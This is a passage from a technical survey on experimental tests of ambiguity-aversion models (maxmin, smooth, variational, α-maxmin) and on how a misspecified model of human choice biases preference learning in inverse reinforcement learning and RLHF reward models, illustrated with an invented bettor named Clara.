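because the penalty is never negative, so c(P) ≥ λ·c(P). Scaling down the chances can therefore lower the matching probability by less than the same proportion, but never by more. Relative aversion fell for 34 of the 70 participants, or almost half, which is the opposite direction. This is an inference from the formula and not one of Baillon and Placido's own tests. If it is right, variational preferences fit these people no better than maxmin does, despite their greater flexibility.

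Many of the violations, however, were small, and when the added chance was one half, constant absolute aversion predicted most people's matching probabilities to within 10 per cent. The researchers also tried an urn whose composition depended on the Dutch stock index, but they could not apply the tests because participants were, on average, neutral to that ambiguity.

### Evidence from fitted models

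Berger and Bosetti (2016), in *Ellsberg re-revisited*, also found falling absolute aversion, but they estimated relative aversion to be roughly constant. Their 189 students in Milan chose between bets with known chances and bets for which two experts gave different probabilities. In one choice, the first option was an even chance of €35 or €1. The second had the same prizes, but one expert put the chance of €35 at 80 per cent and the other at 21 per cent.

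Berger and Bosetti fitted the smooth model with flexible functions for attitudes to risk and ambiguity. Their result depends on those functions and on the assumption that participants trusted both experts equally. They also estimated one set of parameters for everyone, so relative aversion could be constant on average while rising for some people and falling for others.

The two studies' results differ less than their labels suggest. In the scaling comparisons that Baillon and Placido considered most reliable, the average departure was only 1 or 2 percentage points. Both studies reject constant absolute aversion, which also counts against the exponential version of the smooth model and therefore against multiplier preferences.

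In another of Berger and Bosetti's tasks, one expert was certain that a bet would pay €25 and the other was certain that it would pay €4. A maxmin chooser who considers both forecasts possible should value the bet at €4. Participants valued it at between €10.25 and €11.80 on average, slightly less than they valued an even chance of the same amounts. Only two of the 169 people with consistent answers always chose the sure amount over the bet. These results reject maxmin with both forecasts in the set of probabilities, but not with a narrower set.

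### Better off in utility or in money

In these tests, being better off means having more utility. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Wealth Effects*, ask instead what happens when someone has more money. The two questions have the same answer if utility is proportional to money, but not if the person is risk-averse.

Suppose a person's utility for x euros is −exp(−ρx), with ρ above zero. An extra w euros multiplies every utility by exp(−ρw), so extra wealth scales utilities rather than adding a constant to them. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of models, only people with constant absolute risk aversion or risk neutrality can be classified by how wealth affects their ambiguity aversion. For anyone else, changing attitudes to risk interfere with this classification.

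Baillon and Placido could classify 50 participants in this way. Among the 22 who were risk-averse, the choices implied that greater wealth would make ten more averse to ambiguity, make three less averse, and leave nine unchanged. The main result therefore doesn't show that richer people mind ambiguity less. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that if risk-averse people became more averse to ambiguity as their wealth rose, this would rule out variational preferences, which agrees with the inference from scaling.

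### Hedging between two unknowns

Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2019), in *Discriminating Between Models of Ambiguity Attitude*, designed another test to distinguish α-maxmin from the smooth model. It checks whether people like to spread their exposure over two separate ambiguities, as an investor might spread money over two shares.

The experiment used decks of ten cards, five black and five red. Each deck had one or four spades, with clubs as the other black cards, and one or four hearts, with diamonds as the other red cards. A bag held balls numbered 1 or 4 in unknown proportion. In the two-ball condition, the experimenter drew one ball to set the number of spades, put it back, and drew again to set the number of hearts.

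Participants valued three bets that each paid €20. One paid if the card was a spade, another paid if it was a heart, and a mixed bet paid if a die came up even and the card was a spade or a heart. The table gives each bet's chance of winning.

| Spades and hearts in the deck | Bet on spade | Bet on heart | Mixed bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 and 4 | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| 4 and 1 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
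| 4 and 4 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

All three bets have the same worst chance and the same best chance, so α-maxmin implies that they are equally good. With α = 0.7, for example, each is worth 0.19 times the utility of the prize. Under the smooth model, an ambiguity-averse person prefers the mixed bet because its chances vary less. With the square-root function and equal weight on the four decks, the mixed bet is worth 0.237 and the others 0.225.

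People might like or dislike the mixed bet for reasons other than hedging, such as the die. The researchers therefore included a one-ball condition, in which a single ball set both numbers. The two ambiguities then move together, so mixing provides no hedge and both models predict indifference.

Based on their choices in a separate pair of bets, 31 of the 97 participants were ambiguity-averse, 16 were ambiguity-seeking and 50 were neutral. On average, the ambiguity-averse participants valued the mixed bet €1.06 more than the single bets in the two-ball condition, but only €0.12 more in the one-ball condition. In the two-ball condition, 21 of the 31 valued the mixed bet more, three valued it equally and seven valued it less.

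These results weakly support the smooth model over α-maxmin. Under the smooth model, the 16 ambiguity-seeking participants should have valued the mixed bet less than the single bets, but on average they valued it slightly more. When Cubitt and colleagues treated differences of up to 20 cents as neutral, the ambiguity-averse group shrank to 25 people and its preference for the mixed bet was no longer statistically significant.

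The prediction for maxmin also depends on the set of priors. If a person left out the deck with one spade and one heart, the mixed bet's lowest chance of winning would be 25 per cent, and she would prefer that bet under maxmin too. But she would have little reason to leave that deck out, since participants knew it was possible.

The test does not reject variational preferences as a whole. Multiplier preferences over the possible decks, for example, are equivalent to a smooth model with an exponential function, so they also imply that an ambiguity-averse person prefers the mixed bet.

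### Machina's reflection example

A thought experiment by the economist Mark Machina (2009) suggests the opposite. An urn contains 50 balls that are red or blue and 50 that are green or purple, with unknown proportions within each group. The bets pay the following amounts.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
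| 4 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Bet 2 pays 100 on any red or blue ball, so only the unknown split between green and purple affects its payoff. In bet 3, only the split between red and blue does. In bets 1 and 4, both splits matter. Akita and Nakamura (2025) argue in *Randomization and ambiguity perception* that an ambiguity-averse person would naturally prefer bet 2 to bet 1 and bet 3 to bet 4, and report that L'Haridon and Placido confirmed this pattern in a 2010 experiment.

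Choquet expected utility rules out this pattern. Bets 1 and 2 differ only in whether the top prize depends on blue or green, so preferring bet 2 requires v(green) > v(blue). Bets 3 and 4 differ in the same way, so preferring bet 3 requires v(blue) > v(green). The two inequalities contradict each other, as in Ellsberg's urn.

Maxmin rules it out as well. Let b and g be the probabilities of blue and green, and suppose that utility is proportional to money. In hundreds, the expected payoffs are

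bets 1 and 4: 0.5 + b + g

bet 2: 0.5 + 2g

bet 3: 0.5 + 2b.

The lowest value of b + g is at least the lowest b plus the lowest g. Bets 1 and 4 are therefore worth at least the average of bets 2 and 3, so bets 2 and 3 cannot both be better. The same argument rules out the pattern under variational preferences and the smooth model with ambiguity aversion, because averaging two exposures never makes a person worse off in those models. It also holds for curved utility functions.

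This conflicts with the card experiment. Bets 1 and 4 spread exposure over two separate ambiguities, as the mixed bet does. Ambiguity-averse participants liked spreading their exposure in the card experiment, but people avoided it in Machina's example, possibly because bets 2 and 3 guarantee a payoff of 100 on a known half of the balls, while the mixed bet's alternatives don't.

Akita and Nakamura propose a model in which a person can narrow her set of priors with mental effort. She needs to think about only one split for bet 2 but two for bet 1, so she can prefer bet 2. However, the version that explains Machina's example also implies that the mixed bet in the card experiment is never better than a single bet, and the choices of most of the ambiguity-averse participants contradicted this.

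### Gains and losses

The additive axiom also links attitudes to gains and losses. Losing €15 if an event happens is equivalent, in utility, to losing €15 for sure and winning it back if the event does not happen. If the axiom holds, then

matching probability of a loss on E = 1 − matching probability of a gain on "not E",

provided that the two bets have equal stakes in utility. Someone who is averse to ambiguity about an even chance of a gain should therefore be equally averse to ambiguity about an even chance of a loss.

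The American survey by Dimmock and colleagues allows a rough check. Respondents' average matching probability was 48 per cent for the gain, so it should have been 52 per cent for the loss. It was 48.6 per cent, so they slightly preferred the ambiguous loss to one with known odds. The difference is small, and the loss was hypothetical.

The wider fourfold pattern of attitudes to likely and unlikely gains and losses can satisfy this equation. In the American data, the matching probability for the unlikely gain was 24 per cent instead of 10. The equation then gives a matching probability of 76 per cent for a loss with a 90 per cent chance, which is also ambiguity seeking. α-maxmin and Choquet expected utility can therefore produce the fourfold pattern, but maxmin and variational preferences cannot, because they rule out ambiguity seeking.

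Even chances test the axiom more sharply. Baillon and Placido cite Trautmann and Wakker (2018), who showed that people violate axioms of this kind because their attitudes to ambiguity differ between gains and losses. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015) used matching probabilities for gains and losses to test which models could explain such differences. Source theory can explain them if it uses separate weighting functions for gains and losses, as prospect theory does.

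### Compound lotteries

All these tests assume that people handle known probabilities in the standard way, which includes valuing a lottery with several stages by its overall probabilities (reducing compound lotteries). Someone who does not reduce compound lotteries may dislike Ellsberg's urn because it seems to have two stages, first the composition and then the draw, rather than because its probabilities are unknown.

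Halevy's 2007 experiment with four boxes of chips supported this explanation. People who were averse to ambiguity usually also failed to reduce compound lotteries with known probabilities. But people counted as reducing these lotteries only if they named exactly the same price for several boxes, which is a demanding standard. On average, people preferred the compound lotteries to the ambiguous box, so the number of stages did not fully explain their aversion to ambiguity.

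Later studies, several of which Berger and Bosetti summarise, found a weaker or less consistent link. Abdellaoui and co-authors (2015) found that engineering students could reduce compound lotteries and still react to ambiguity. Harrison and co-authors (2015) found that people failed to reduce compound lotteries when they made many choices and received payment for one at random, but not when they made a single choice. The random selection adds another stage to the lottery, which might explain the difference.

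Berger and Bosetti made the compound lottery as simple as possible. Participants chose a colour to bet on and compared an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls with each of three others:

- a two-stage urn, in which a coin toss decided whether all the balls were red or all were black
- an expert urn, which one expert said was all red and another said was all black
- an ambiguous urn, with red and black balls in unknown proportion.

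The table shows how many of the 189 students were indifferent between the known urn and each alternative.

| | Neutral to the ambiguous urn | Not neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to the two-stage urn | 32 | 102 |
| Not indifferent to the two-stage urn | 7 | 48 |
| Indifferent to the expert urn | 27 | 32 |
| Not indifferent to the expert urn | 12 | 118 |

Most students (134) reduced the compound lottery, and 102 of them still reacted to ambiguity. The students' answers about the expert urn predicted their attitude to ambiguity much better than their answers about the compound lottery did. The researchers found a similar difference among 91 participants at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris, although only 52 per cent of them reduced the compound lottery.

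Cubitt and colleagues also repeated their card experiment with known probabilities. Another 86 students watched the experimenter fill the bag with equal numbers of 1s and 4s. With no ambiguity, everyone who reduced compound lotteries should have been neutral, but 36 of the 86 were not, compared with 47 of 97 in the main experiment. The test used to classify people as ambiguity-averse may therefore partly measure something else, such as confusion about the stages of the bet. However, the preference for the mixed bet was no longer stronger in the two-ball condition than in the one-ball condition. Hedging seemed to matter more when the probabilities were unknown, although the researchers did not assign people to the two experiments at random.

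These results bear on two versions of the smooth model. In Klibanoff and colleagues' version, people reduce compound lotteries with known probabilities, whether or not they are averse to ambiguity. In Seo's (2009) version, people who are averse to ambiguity fail to reduce these lotteries. Halevy's results favour Seo's version, Berger and Bosetti's favour Klibanoff and colleagues', and the card experiments give some support to each.

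### Do Allais's and Ellsberg's choices go together?

Probability weighting could produce both sets of choices if people apply it one stage at a time. Suppose someone thinks that Ellsberg's urn is equally likely to hold 15 or 45 black balls, and uses the prospect theory weighting function with γ = 0.6. A bet on black then has a 1/6 or 1/2 chance of winning. She weights these chances to get 0.239 and 0.416. She then gives the better composition a weight of w(0.5), or 0.416, and the worse one the rest:

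0.416 × 0.416 + 0.584 × 0.239 ≈ 0.313.

The bet on red has a known one-third chance and is worth 0.333, so she prefers it. She also narrowly prefers "black or yellow" (0.505) to "red or yellow" (0.504). The same weighting function leads her to make Allais's choices.

If this were the main cause of ambiguity aversion, people who show the Allais pattern should avoid ambiguity too. Dean and Ortoleva's theory also derives both kinds of behaviour from a single axiom about hedging. In an experiment that Berger and Bosetti cite, Dean and Ortoleva (2015) found, as Halevy had, that attitudes to compound lotteries and ambiguity were closely associated. This is only indirect evidence that ambiguity aversion is linked to the Allais pattern, because people can fail to reduce compound lotteries without showing the common ratio or common consequence effect.

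Results for the expert urn suggest that weighting by stages is not the whole explanation. If both experts seem equally reliable, the bet is an even chance of certain success or certain failure. Weighting by stages then values it at w(0.5), the same as a bet on the known urn. Someone who trusted one expert more could bet on that expert's colour and have, in their view, a better than even chance of winning. Yet 62 per cent of the students were more averse to the expert urn than to the known one.

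### When expected utility fails for known probabilities

Baillon and Placido found that expected utility described their participants poorly even when the probabilities were known. On average, people sought risk when the chance of the better outcome was 25 per cent and avoided it when the chance was 75 per cent. The additive test assumes that a known chance adds the same utility in every state, which is true only if people do not distort probabilities.

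The distortion can look like falling ambiguity aversion. Consider an α-maxmin chooser with α = 0.7 and the original range of 0.15 to 0.35, who weights probabilities by

w(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^0.55],

which is close to the estimates for these participants. Her matching probability is 0.206. When red also wins, it is 0.719, an increase of 0.513 instead of 0.5. A researcher would conclude that her aversion had fallen, although α and her set of priors had not changed. The average excess in the experiment was only 0.02 to 0.04, so weighting could account for part of it. Baillon and Placido therefore counted only departures above 5 per cent when they classified people, because their simulations suggested that weighting would rarely cause larger ones in the additive test.

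This does not affect a maxmin chooser who looks only at the worst composition in the same way. She always prefers a higher chance, so she matches 0.15 and then 0.65 however she weights probabilities.

The hedging test is more robust for a similar reason. Cubitt and colleagues show that its predictions hold as long as people prefer higher chances of winning and can reduce very simple compound lotteries. Under α-maxmin, the three bets still share the same best and worst cases. Under the smooth model, a person who prefers the unambiguous bet in the classification task will still prefer the mixed bet.

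The failure of expected utility affects each model differently.

| Model | Effect of weighting known probabilities |
|---|---|
| Maxmin and α-maxmin | Estimates of the set of priors or α can absorb the weighting |
| Variational | The penalty function can absorb it, and the additive test is no longer exact |
| Smooth | The function φ can absorb it and make ambiguity aversion look stronger or weaker |
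| Choquet | The Anscombe and Aumann version has the same problem, but the version with Savage's acts does not |
| Source theory | None, because the model already has a weighting function for known probabilities |

Replacing expected utility with a weighted rule within each prior lets maxmin, variational preferences and the smooth model produce Allais's choices. This repair adds at least one parameter per person, and the additive axiom then applies to weighted utilities instead of known chances of winning.

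## What does a preference learner get wrong if its model of choice is wrong?

A rule that describes choice more accurately than expected utility gives a preference learner more parameters to estimate, so it helps to know how much error assuming expected utility causes. An invented example illustrates the main problems.

Clara follows maxmin expected utility and has linear utility, so she values a bet with known odds at its expected payoff. One bet pays her $100 if a new café survives its first year, and another pays $100 if it closes. She thinks the probability of survival could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Since she judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff, she values both at $30.

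### Misreading Clara's bets

A learner that assumes Clara maximizes expected utility, and is given her linear utility function, can calculate her probabilities from her valuations of the two bets. They imply a 0.3 probability that the café survives and a 0.3 probability that it closes. These can't both be right, because they must add up to 1.

If the learner sees only the bet on survival, it will conclude that Clara is pessimistic about the café and predict that she values the bet on closure at $70. If it then buys that bet for her at $60, it pays twice what the bet is worth to her.

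Allowing for random error doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Clara chooses many times between a sure $40 and one of the two bets, with each bet offered equally often, and always takes the $40. With a single prior and linear utility, the values of the two bets must add up to $100, so a bet is worth $50 on average, $10 more than the sure amount. Under the logit rule, β = 0 therefore fits her choices better than any positive β, and the learner would conclude that she chooses at random, although she followed the same rule every time.

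Another learner might fix the prior at 0.5 and estimate Clara's utility instead. If it assumes that u(x) = xʳ, her valuations imply

0.5·100ʳ = 30ʳ, and so r = ln 0.5 / ln 0.3 ≈ 0.58.

This is a strongly curved utility function, which would make Clara very averse to risk. It fits both bets perfectly, so the data show no sign of a problem. Changing the prize doesn't reveal one either. If the bets pay $50, Clara values each at $15, exactly as the learner predicts.

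The error appears when the learner asks about known odds.

| Known chance of $100 | Clara's value | Learner's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $2 |
| 50% | $50 | $30 |
| 90% | $90 | $83 |

The learner has mistaken a dislike of unknown odds for a dislike of risk. If Clara had $100 and a known 10 per cent chance of losing it, the learner would pay up to $17 to insure her, while she would pay no more than $10.

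### What known and unknown odds reveal together

Clara is indifferent between a bet on survival and a known 0.3 chance of the same prize, and the same is true of a bet on closure. These matching probabilities add up to 0.6 instead of 1, so no single prior explains them, whatever her utility function is.

A learner can infer Clara's utility from bets with known odds only if it also knows how she treats probabilities. Suppose another person squares both probabilities and dollar amounts, with w(p) = p² and u(x) = x². This person values a chance p of winning $x, and otherwise nothing, at $px, just as Clara does. The learner can tell them apart using bets with two positive prizes. Clara values an even chance of $100 or $50 at $75, while the other person values it at about $66.

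Even with all these questions, the learner can't fully separate Clara's beliefs from her attitude to ambiguity. An α-maxmin chooser with α = 0.7 who considers every probability from 0 to 1 would also value both bets at $30.

*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) proves that questions about known odds can identify both how bad a person considers each outcome and how much extra weight she gives to the worst ones. The learner sets the probabilities in each question and observes which option she picks. With enough randomly designed questions, it finds the right combination. The proof assumes that the learner starts with a finite list of candidate combinations that includes the true one.

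Choices with uncertain outcomes can also reveal more about preferences than clear-cut ones. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the loss from missing a heart attack. The doctor should treat when the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If every diagnosis were certain, all doctors would act alike whatever their value of c, so nobody could infer it from their decisions. When diagnoses are uncertain, the probability at which a doctor starts treating reveals c. A learner needs fewer decisions to estimate c if many patients are close to that threshold.

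Laidlaw and Russell generally assume that the decision maker and the learner both know the odds. If the odds are ambiguous, the learner's estimate of the decision maker's preferences can be biased. Suppose a doctor's tests put the probability of a heart attack somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. Treating a healthy patient has a cost of c, and missing a heart attack has a cost of 1 − c. A maxmin doctor chooses the option whose highest expected cost is lower. If his c is 0.35, that cost is 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315 if he treats the patient and 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325 if he doesn't, so he treats. A learner that assumes he uses the midpoint, 0.3, will infer that c is at most 0.3, and so overestimate how much he minds missing a heart attack compared with treating a healthy patient.

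### Separating a planner from its reward

The questions about known odds exposed an error because the learner made some assumptions, such as that Clara prefers more money to less. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a learner could infer without any such assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the rule that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases. Her behaviour is a policy π, which specifies what she does in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. To make the learner's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it is given the entire policy.

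Every reward function is compatible with a person's policy π, because for any reward function R there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π. The consequences could be severe when a machine tries to act on the person's behalf. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the machine does, some compatible reward function makes its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

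Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any compatible pair generates the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs need hardly any more code than the policy:

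- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function

A realistic account of someone's goals and biases would probably be longer than any of these. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also produces an explanation about as simple as the original. For example, if Clara hated money and always chose the option she liked least, she would give the same answers to every question above, including those about known odds.

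The result on simplicity is less rigorous than the result on compatibility, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only that the simplicity result should hold for any reasonable language. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the person's planner or reward that observation alone can't supply. The proof by Cheng and colleagues is consistent with this because its finite list of candidates excludes the absurd explanations from the start.

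### Which errors leave the reward usable?

In practice, learners assume a planner, a model of how rewards lead to behaviour, and it is never exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes in the planner are harmless. Suppose the learner assumes that behaviour follows a model f, but it follows g. If the person's true reward is R, the learner observes g(R) and picks a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The model f is robust to the mistake if every such R′ is close enough to R. The definition also requires that f can produce any behaviour that g can, and that the learner would infer a reward close enough to R if f were correct.

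"Close enough" can mean that R and R′ have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The answers differ for the standard models.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimisation | None | None |
| Boltzmann rule | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |

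A learner that uses the Boltzmann rule treats the most frequent action as the best one. If the person chooses the best actions most often, the learner will identify them correctly, even if it is wrong about how often she makes each mistake. To get the whole ranking right, it must also estimate how much better one action is than another. A wrong β multiplies all these differences by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

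Clara fails even the weaker condition if the learner assigns the café a 0.5 chance of surviving. By that estimate, a bet on survival has an expected payoff of $50, so she always chooses the worse action when she takes a sure $40 instead.

Skalse and Abate's most pessimistic results are for a learner that is wrong about the probabilities the person uses. Even a tiny error can then lead to a very inaccurate reward function. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or Y, and the learner assumes that each has a 50 per cent chance. Adding m to the reward for X and subtracting m from the reward for Y leaves the expected reward unchanged, so the learner can't rule out any value of m. If X really has a 51 per cent chance, the change adds 0.02m to the action's expected reward, which can outweigh everything else if m is large enough. A similar result holds for the discount factor, which determines how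 much less a reward is worth if it comes later.

These theorems show that some reward function consistent with the data is badly wrong, but not that a learner would select it. A learner could rule out most values of m if it were given the information that Clara's utility depends only on money and that she always prefers more of it.

Skalse and Abate also prove that small changes in behaviour can correspond to opposite reward functions. With β = 1, a person who prefers X to Y by 0.01 units chooses X 50.25 per cent of the time, while someone with the opposite preference chooses X 49.75 per cent of the time. A small error in the observed frequencies could therefore reverse the inferred preference. They note that their proof relies on people who barely care about any outcome, which they consider unlikely in practice. They left models of risk aversion, including prospect theory, to future work.

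### How quickly do errors grow?

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a better model of human behaviour guarantees a better estimate of the reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and actual choice probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ.

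For tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, Hong and colleagues prove that an almost perfect model of choice can, in the worst case, still produce an error in the learned preferences more than half as large as the maximum possible. This holds even if the data contain only the person's most likely actions.

Hong and colleagues' construction changes the person's behaviour only near the observed actions. Suppose a learner sees someone turn a dial to 0.62, and people with one particular reward function are a billion times more likely than the learner expects to choose a setting in an extremely narrow band around 0.62. The band is so narrow that their overall choice probabilities barely change, but because the observation falls inside it, the learner may attribute the choice to a completely different reward function. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the bias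 has to match the data exactly.

They also found a condition that keeps the error bounded. Suppose that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least κ. Then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/κ) × model error,

where the model error is an average over the situations that the person encounters. Roughly, the condition means that if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. Many natural biases satisfy it, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that doesn't. They also assume that the data would identify a single best reward if the model were right. Skalse and Abate criticise that assumption as unrealistic, and they object that the distance between parameters can be small even when two reward functions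 are very different.

Simulations supported the optimistic result. Hong and colleagues gave simulated people false beliefs about how the world works, or made them short-sighted, and the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the learner's model of them. They also recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The learner had to infer the position of the pad, and its estimates improved as its model of the players became more accurate. The "true" human behaviour in this test came from a model trained to imitate the pooled games of all ten players.

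Small errors in probabilities are harmless in one paper and potentially disastrous in the other because the papers differ in how many reward functions the learner considers. In *Lunar Lander* the learner estimates one number, while Skalse and Abate allow a separate reward for every possible transition between states. The estimate of Clara's utility also has only one parameter, r, and its error grows smoothly as the range of probabilities she considers widens. If she considered probabilities from 0.49 to 0.51, the learner would infer an exponent of 0.97, close to the true value of 1. A range from 0.45 to 0.55 would give 0.87, and her actual range gives 0.58.

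### When irrational choices reveal more

A departure from perfect rationality can make preferences easier to infer if the learner models it correctly. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) showed this with simulated people whose true rewards they knew.

In one simulation, a driver merged into a lane between two cars. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much she valued speed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead also merged, unless she cared enough about speed to try to overtake the car in front by going off the road. With four possible reward functions, a learner with no evidence would have a log loss of 1.39, where lower is better. A learner with the correct model of the driver had a loss of 1.38 after watching the far-sighted driver and 0.69 after watching the short-sighted one.

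Random errors can help the learner for a similar reason. Someone who always takes the better of two options never shows how much better it is. Under the logit rule, the learner can infer this from how often the person picks the worse option.

Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality in randomly generated decision problems. Seven of them made the reward easier to infer, at least at some strengths. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, which changed how people valued gains and losses but didn't distort probabilities. Another bias made people overestimate the chance of either good or bad outcomes. Its pessimistic version reweights probabilities as multiplier preferences do, but without the penalty. The best results came from an optimistic version, so these results don't show that ambiguity aversion would help a learner.

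These benefits depend on a suitable model. When the learner treated biased people as if they followed the Boltzmann rule, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. But knowing the type of bias, even without its strength, was often enough for the learner to do much better than it did with the Boltzmann rule.

### Comparisons used to train language models

Recent work on misspecification has focused on language models trained from human comparisons. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which applies the logit rule to a score for each answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that even if this model is right, comparisons identify only differences in reward.

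The Bradley–Terry model also restricts which combinations of preferences are possible. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the score differences around any three answers must add up to zero. For example, if people prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time and B to C 73 per cent of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 88 per cent of the time. If the real figure is 60 per cent, no set of scores can fit all three comparisons. The paper introduces a measure of this inconsistency that is zero exactly when the model holds.

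A constructed example in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that the fitted scores can rank two groups of answers in the wrong order. One group contains answers a and b, and the other contains c and d. People usually prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b, so their preferences form a cycle. A weighted measure of the true preferences favours the group with a and b, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives that group the lower average reward.

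Differences between the people who make the comparisons cause further problems. Suppose half of them share Clara's preferences, and the other half have linear utility and give the café a 0.5 chance of surviving. If they choose between $40 and a bet on survival, half take the money and half take the bet. A reward model fitted to everyone's choices would give the two options equal scores, although nobody is indifferent between them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that, in general, pooled comparisons estimate the result of a rule for combining people's preferences, not a neutral "human preference". *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that learners can't identify the different types of people in such a group from pairwise comparisons and need rankings of at least three answers.

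Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, can fail even when its assumptions about people are correct. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can reverse the order of people's preferences if the language model can't represent the true reward.

A test of the Bradley–Terry model might not detect ambiguity aversion. Suppose Clara makes logit errors around her maxmin values. The model then fits her choices perfectly, with scores proportional to 30 for each bet on the café, 40 for a sure $40 and 50 for a known even chance of $100. A developer who interprets these scores as expected utilities, with utility linear in money, would wrongly conclude that Clara values owning both bets at $60. Together the bets pay $100 whether or not the café survives,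 so she values them at $100.

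## Which models of risk and ambiguity have preference learners used?

A learner that assumed maxmin instead of expected utility would not have misread Clara's bets. Robotics researchers built such a learner in 2017, and others have since used parts of prospect theory. Separately, other researchers train models to predict people's risky choices without estimating what they want.

### Learning a set of probabilities

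Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, proposed the first version, which Singh and colleagues extended. They assume that a person considers a set of probability distributions and picks the action whose highest expected cost over the set is lowest. In symbols, the person chooses the action a that minimises

max Σₛ P(s)·C(a, s), over every P in the set,

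where C(a, s) is the cost of action a in state s. If utility is minus the cost, the highest expected cost is the lowest expected utility, so this is the maxmin rule. When the cost is an amount of money, utility is linear, as Clara's is.

The researchers took the rule from finance, where it is called a coherent risk measure. It assumes that adding a fixed cost to every outcome, or multiplying every cost by the same number, leaves choices unchanged. But Baillon and Placido ran two tests of this assumption, and most of their participants failed at least one.

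In an invented example, a driver follows a car that may brake. Her ideal gap is 40 metres if it brakes and 10 metres if it doesn't, and her loss is the squared difference between the actual and ideal gaps. The learner is given her loss function but not the set of braking probabilities she considers.

1. The learner starts with every braking probability from 0 to 1.
2. It sees her leave a gap of 22 metres. If the braking probability is q, the best gap is 10 + 30q metres, so 22 metres is best when q = 0.4.
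3. At 22 metres her expected cost is 324q + 144(1 − q), which equals 216 when q = 0.4. The learner removes every probability that would make this cost higher, meaning all those above 0.4. If she had considered a higher probability, she would have left a larger gap.
4. The learner repeats this for each demonstration and keeps only the probabilities that it has never removed.

If a maxmin driver considers probabilities from 0.2 to 0.4 that the car in front will brake, the learner would have found her upper limit but not her lower one. To find the lower limit, it must see her in a situation where she is worse off if the car doesn't brake.

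Singh and colleagues prove that the learner will eventually predict the person's actions exactly, given unlimited demonstrations from varied situations and a suitably curved cost function. In a simulation with three states, about 20 demonstrations were enough to closely approximate the set. The proof assumes that people never make mistakes. If the driver once leaves only 19 metres by mistake, the learner permanently removes every probability above 0.3.

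The learner can also estimate an unknown cost function if it is a weighted sum of features chosen by the researcher, such as distance and relative speed. The unknown probabilities and weights always appear multiplied together, so the learner estimates their products. For example, with two states and two features, the products might be 0.28 and 0.12 for the first state and 0.42 and 0.18 for the second. Because the probabilities and the weights each add up to 1, the probabilities must be 0.4 and 0.6 and the weights 0.7 and 0.3. Estimated products rarely factor exactly, so the method recovers the probabilities and weights only approximately.

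A person whose choices fit a wide set of probabilities may still know the odds. For example, she may know that a $100 loss has a 10 per cent chance, but judge the option by the average of the worst fifth of outcomes. She acts as if the expected loss were $50, like a maxmin chooser who thinks the probability could be as high as one half. To distinguish the two, a learner would have to compare her choices under known and unknown odds.

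### Driving behind an erratic car

Singh and colleagues tested the method on ten people in a driving simulator. Each person had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car randomly continued as before, accelerated, slowed down or changed lanes. Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities, which were 30, 30, 30 and 10 per cent. They practised for a minute, drove for a second minute to train the learner, and drove for a third to test its predictions.

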